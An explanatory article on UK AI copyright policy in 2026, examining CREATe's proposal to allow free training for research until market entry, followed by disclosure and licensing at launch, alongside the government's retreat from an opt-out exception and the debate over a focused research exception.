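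### The government drops its preference

The consultation received 11,520 responses, and only 3 per cent of respondents supported the government's preferred option. Most responses came from rightsholders and the creative industries, and many repeated or built on template letters that campaigners had circulated, so the 3 per cent figure does not measure public opinion. DLA Piper (2026) reports that technology companies were more favourable to both the opt-out and a broad exception without one. But some respondents from the AI and research sectors complained that the opt-out would leave the UK more restrictive than other countries.

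On 18 March 2026 the Technology Secretary, Liz Kendall, announced that the government no longer preferred an exception with an opt-out, which the law firm MFMac (2026) calls "a significant reversal" of policy. The government cited the strong views in the consultation, gaps in the evidence, and rapid changes in AI and in other countries' laws. It did not adopt another option, and Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* pointed out that the government had not ruled out some other exception later.

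The government repeated this position in its response to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026) covered on 22 May. The committee's chair, Baroness Keeley, welcomed the confirmation. In a statement Currier reposted, she said the opt-out would have been "unworkable" and would have unfairly burdened individual rightsholders. Slaughter and May's *The IP Brief July 2026* (2026) still described the government as largely deferring its decisions, and suggested that rightsholders who had been waiting for Parliament might now go to court instead.

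## What did he propose instead, and could it work?

Instead of the opt-out, Kretschmer and his co-authors proposed letting developers train on protected works without permission while they were doing research, whether commercial or not. Developers would have to disclose and license the works they had used at market entry, when they first offered a model or a product built on it commercially. Authors and performers would have a right to part of the licence fees.

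This could work for a small firm that can afford to retrain its model before launch. It is much less suitable for developers of the largest models, because one refused licence could make a very expensive training run worthless.

### Free research before launch

The first part of the proposal would extend section 29A to all research before market entry. In CREATe's published summary, Kretschmer and his co-authors objected that the present ban on passing on copies makes it hard for academic institutions to form partnerships with each other, let alone with companies, and stops researchers from sharing training datasets more widely.

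Hospitals have the same problem. According to *Copyright maximalism will stifle a research-intensive digital economy* in Times Higher Education, an NHS trust that wants to share AI training data with another trust must seek permission again for everything it used. The Libraries and Archives Copyright Alliance told the government that the exception should also allow for peer review and accuracy checking. A reviewer who wants to rerun an analysis now may be unable to get the files.

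Kretschmer and his co-authors wanted to drop the distinction between commercial and non-commercial research, which EU law had required. The distinction excludes a lot of AI work because, as Pinsent Masons notes, developers of most transformational AI hope to commercialise it eventually. They also warned that uncertainty over the database right, which section 29A does not cover, presents "considerable risks for research".

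Suppose a start-up in Glasgow wants to sell an assistant that answers cookery questions. It buys 1,000 digital cookbooks, subscribes to some food magazines and collects recipes from open websites. Under the present law, it needs licences before it copies any of this to train a commercial model. Under the proposal, it would still pay for the books and subscriptions, assuming the lawful access condition remained, but it would owe nothing for the copying. It could adapt an open model, test several versions, and give the dataset to a university that studies whether such models give unsafe food advice. If the assistant proved useless and the start-up abandoned it, the start-up would never owe a licence fee.

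### Disclosure and licences at launch

Once the start-up began selling the assistant, it would have to disclose which works it had used and obtain licences for them. UK law does not currently require AI developers to disclose their training material. Rightsholders can sometimes obtain the information by suing, but the UK Government acknowledges that this can be expensive for both sides.

Disclosure also matters for working out whom to pay. In the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025), Reema Selhi of the Design and Artists Copyright Society said that the same picture might appear on a book cover, inside the book and in someone's photograph of a gallery. Her society had not yet joined a planned collective licence for AI training, because it could not tell where developers were getting their images.

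The licences could be expensive. Ed Newton-Rex, who runs Fairly Trained, a non-profit that campaigns for creators' rights in generative AI, told the same hearing that HarperCollins had been licensing books to AI companies for $5,000 each. At that price, the start-up would owe $5 million for its cookbooks before it had sold anything. He also described a deal he had worked on at Stability AI, in which the company licensed 800,000 songs in return for a share of revenue. A deal like that would suit a start-up much better, because it would pay little until it had customers.

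### Models trained abroad

An American company might train a rival cookery assistant in the United States and sell it in Glasgow. Because copyright is territorial, UK law might not apply to the training.

The *Getty Images v Stability AI* case shows how much this matters. DLA Piper (2026) notes that Getty dropped many of its most interesting claims at trial. One was its claim about training, which it dropped because it had no evidence that the training had happened in the UK. That left Getty arguing that Stability AI infringed copyright by bringing the finished model into the country, and the High Court rejected this on 4 November 2025. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, but the appeal will leave some matters open, as the title of Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* indicates.

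Kretschmer and his co-authors meant their transparency duties to address this problem. A duty that starts at market entry can apply to anyone who sells a model in the UK, wherever they trained it. The EU and California already tie disclosure rules to market access, so a British company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU has to comply with the EU's rules.

Doing the same for licensing is harder. If American law allows the copying and the model itself contains no copies, a British author might learn that the company had used her book but have no claim against it. Parliament could make a UK licence a condition of selling any model here, but this would go well beyond ordinary territorial copyright, and some developers might keep their models out of the UK. If Parliament required only disclosure from foreign developers, the Glasgow start-up would pay for licences while its American rival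 did not, giving the start-up a good reason to train its next model in America.

### A share for authors and performers

If the start-up did pay for its cookbooks, much of the money would go to publishers, and an old publishing contract may not specify what the author should get from AI licensing. Kretschmer and his co-authors therefore proposed an equitable remuneration right, which would give authors, artists and performers a share of the licensing income that publishers and producers negotiate.

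UK law already gives musicians a similar right. When a venue plays a commercial recording in public, the performers are entitled to equitable remuneration from the recording's copyright owner, and they can't sign away this right. If the AI right worked the same way, the start-up would pay the publisher and the author would claim her share from the publisher.

The submission's main evidence for this right was that creators' earnings had fallen dramatically over the previous decade. CREATe's research, which surveys UK creators repeatedly, found that writers earned £7,000 from self-employed writing, against an overall individual income of £21,479 and a household income of £45,000. Most writers evidently can't live on their writing. But these figures don't show how far earnings have fallen. Most of the decade also came before ChatGPT, so generative AI can hardly be the main cause of the fall.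 The figures are better evidence that writers have a weak market position than that AI has weakened it.

At HarperCollins's price, an author with a half share would receive $2,500 for a book, which is a lot compared with £7,000 a year. But she would get nothing if developers didn't buy licences. A food blogger who owns her copyright would gain nothing from the right, because she has no publisher to claim from. She would need a developer to license her work.

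### What happens if one owner refuses

By early 2026, creators' groups feared that ministers were considering a version of this idea, which became known as the commercial research exception. In *Peers join UK creator groups' call*, Lovelace (2026) reported their concern that AI companies could train models "under the guise of research".

It is not clear that ministers got the idea from CREATe. In its March 2026 report, the government credits CREATe with proposing free research until market entry, but it also mentions an AI developer that had separately proposed an exception for commercial research. The developer wanted this in addition to the opt-out exception, which would have been far more permissive than CREATe's proposal because it would have let companies train models for sale on any work whose owner had not objected.

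VinciWorks' *UK AI copyright in crisis* describes the objections that Newton-Rex and the News Media Association, which represents news publishers, made to a commercial research exception. Most of these objections also apply to CREATe's proposal, because it too lets developers train first and license later.

Newton-Rex called one objection the "single-dissenter problem". If the developer has already trained its model on millions of works, one owner who refuses a licence could make the whole model unusable. If the start-up needs permission from 1,000 owners, and each independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that they all agree is only about 37 per cent (0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times). With 10,000 owners, it falls to about 1 in 22,000.

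Real owners don't decide independently. Many would follow the advice of a publisher or a trade body, so the chance of unanimous agreement is higher than calculated here, but refusals would also tend to come in large groups.

An owner who doesn't object in principle could also hold out for more money. If retraining the model without one cookbook would cost the start-up £50,000, the cookbook's owner could ask for almost that much, even if the book had made no noticeable difference to the model.

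The News Media Association, however, argued that rightsholders would lose bargaining power, because developers would already have copied their work and built something valuable from it. It expected the licensing market to collapse once developers had no reason to pay in advance. Both this and the feared hold-outs could happen. An owner who knows that a developer has used her work, and can afford a lawyer, is in a strong position just before a launch, but an illustrator has little leverage if she never reads the disclosure or if the developer could easily replace her pictures. The developer would also know how much a newspaper's archive had improved its model, while the newspaper would have to guess.

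### Retraining, collective licences and compulsion

The start-up could avoid the problem by treating its research model as a prototype. It would train on everything during the research stage, find out which material helped, ask to license it, and then train a separate commercial model using only works whose owners had agreed. If the owner of one cookbook refused, the start-up could leave that book out and still sell its product.

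This approach requires a second training run. A firm that adapts an existing open model could afford one, but for a large general-purpose model the second run might cost as much as the first. The rule would also have to stop the start-up from using the prototype to write thousands of recipes and then training the commercial model on them, because the commercial model would then benefit from unlicensed books.

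Collective licences would reduce the number of negotiations. The Copyright Licensing Agency told the Lords in December 2025 that it planned to launch a licence for training on text within the next year. The bodies it had consulted represent more than 4,500 publishers and about 130,000 authors.

That licence would be opt-in, so an owner who objects to AI training would stay out of it. It would help the start-up only if the start-up restricted its final model to works in the scheme. If the scheme grew large enough, the start-up might do better to buy the licence at the beginning, and would then have less need for a research exception. A collective licence that also covered owners who had not joined would remove the need to restrict the model. But the licence would be compulsory if those owners could not object, and letting them object would bring back an opt-out.

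Newton-Rex thought a commercial research exception would eventually lead to compulsory licensing, because developers could not otherwise be sure of being able to launch a model. India's government is considering such a scheme, in which developers could train on works without permission and would pay royalties when they commercialised their systems. Payment would fall due at the same stage as in CREATe's proposal, but copyright owners could not refuse. A cookery writer could therefore have to license her recipes to a product that competes with her books.

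Kretschmer and his co-authors wanted to keep an opt-in framework, so compulsory licensing would substantially change their proposal. The UK Government also has doubts about compulsory licensing. Many rightsholders and developers prefer exclusive licences, and setting a payment that all sides consider fair would be difficult.

Of these approaches, training a separate commercial model fits the proposal best. It keeps the owner's right to refuse, but it makes refusals manageable only for developers who can afford to train twice.

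### When does a model enter the market?

The start-up's research stage might not have a clear end. The company might let a restaurant chain try the assistant for free, then charge a few customers for a pilot, and only later launch it publicly. Newton-Rex and the News Media Association both argued that market entry is too blurred a boundary because developers go back and forth between research and commercial work, and rightsholders can't easily monitor this.

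Newton-Rex had told the Lords in December 2025 that OpenAI trained GPT-1, an early language model, on 7,087 self-published books still in copyright. Since the model was not commercial, he added, "Maybe that is okay." GPT-2, trained on 8 million documents, officially made no money either. For GPT-3, OpenAI added a dataset that he said consisted of pirated books, and it later sold access to the model. CREATe's proposal might have covered the first two models. The pirated books would presumably have failed the lawful access condition at any stage.

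Parliament could remove some of the uncertainty by listing the events that count as market entry, such as a customer's first payment. The rule could also extend the duties to any product derived from a research model. Free releases are harder to handle. If publishing a model on the internet counts as market entry, a university would need licences before it could share its results, and the exception would not help the researchers it was meant for. If it doesn't count, a company could take the university's model and sell a product based on it. The law could make the company responsible for the licences, but the company would then need the university's records of the training data.

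Some models never reach the market. The Copyright Licensing Agency found demand for licences among businesses that want to train small language models for internal as well as external use. A bank that uses such a model to answer its employees' questions is no longer doing research, but it isn't selling the model either. The rule would need to set what the bank owes, and if it owed nothing, rightsholders would lose customers who currently seem willing to pay.

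The News Media Association also argued that the exception would breach the three-step test in international copyright law. In 2022, Kretschmer and his co-authors had backed an exception covering any use. CREATe's proposal is easier to defend on this point because owners could still charge for commercial products. But if companies already buy licences for research and development, free use at that stage would take away some of those sales. The seriousness of the conflict would depend on how much of the licensing market comes from research, and the market is too new for anyone to know.

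### The Lords and the focused exception

In a report published on 6 March 2026, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee said developers should get permission and pay before using UK works in commercial models. On other points it was close to Kretschmer and his co-authors. It recommended a statutory duty to disclose training data in enough detail to be useful to rightsholders, but without an excessive burden on small UK firms. It also asked the government to explore ways to make sure that licensing money reaches individual creators.

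The committee argued that a broad commercial exception would remove the incentive to license works for training. This objection is weaker against CREATe's proposal, under which a developer would still need licences to sell its model. The committee also compared the £124 billion that the creative industries contributed to the economy in 2023 with the AI sector's £11.8 billion in 2024. These figures explain the peers' caution, but they don't measure how much either sector would gain or lose from an exception limited to research.

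Owen Meredith, chief executive of the News Media Association, said the Lords select committee was right that ministers must rule out any exception, including one for "commercial research" (*NMA Welcomes Lords Select Committee Report On AI And Copyright*, 2026). The report's summary makes a narrower recommendation, that the government rule out only an exception with an opt-out.

Twelve days later, the government said it would gather evidence on alternatives to its original options. The most popular alternative in the consultation was a "focused exception" for certain uses, such as science and research or online safety. The government suggested that a research version could allow people to build and use AI as an analytical tool, but not to generate content that competes with the works it was trained on. This exception would apply only to lawfully accessed material, which would exclude pirated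 copies.

The focused exception depends on what a model is for, whereas CREATe's proposal depends on when the developer starts selling it. The cookery start-up would benefit from CREATe's proposal until it launched, but would probably get nothing from the focused exception because its assistant competes with cookbooks. A company that analyses medical papers to find new drugs might prefer the focused exception, which could still cover its analysis once it had a product to sell. The government did not settle how far commercial research would qualify, though the European Audiovisual Observatory describes the idea as support for "commercial science and research".

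The government expected the focused exception to help mainly small UK firms and individual developers, and thought companies would probably keep training general-purpose models in the United States. It also expected the exception to damage licensing income less than the others it had considered. It called this analysis illustrative because it had not yet defined the exception's limits. The News Media Association (2026) rejected the idea the same day and warned that an exception for "science and research" or "commercial research" could be even more harmful than the opt-out.

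The government did not introduce any exception in its May 2026 response to the Lords. Its next steps on transparency were modest. Phelan petitioned in *Protect creators' rights* for a legal duty to disclose the works used to train AI, and the government replied on 27 August that it would look at best practice as part of a wider review of how creators control their work.

That review had still not appeared by 13 October, when Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, wrote to the minister for the creative industries. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she asked when he would publish the review, what the government was doing to support collective licensing, and which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright.
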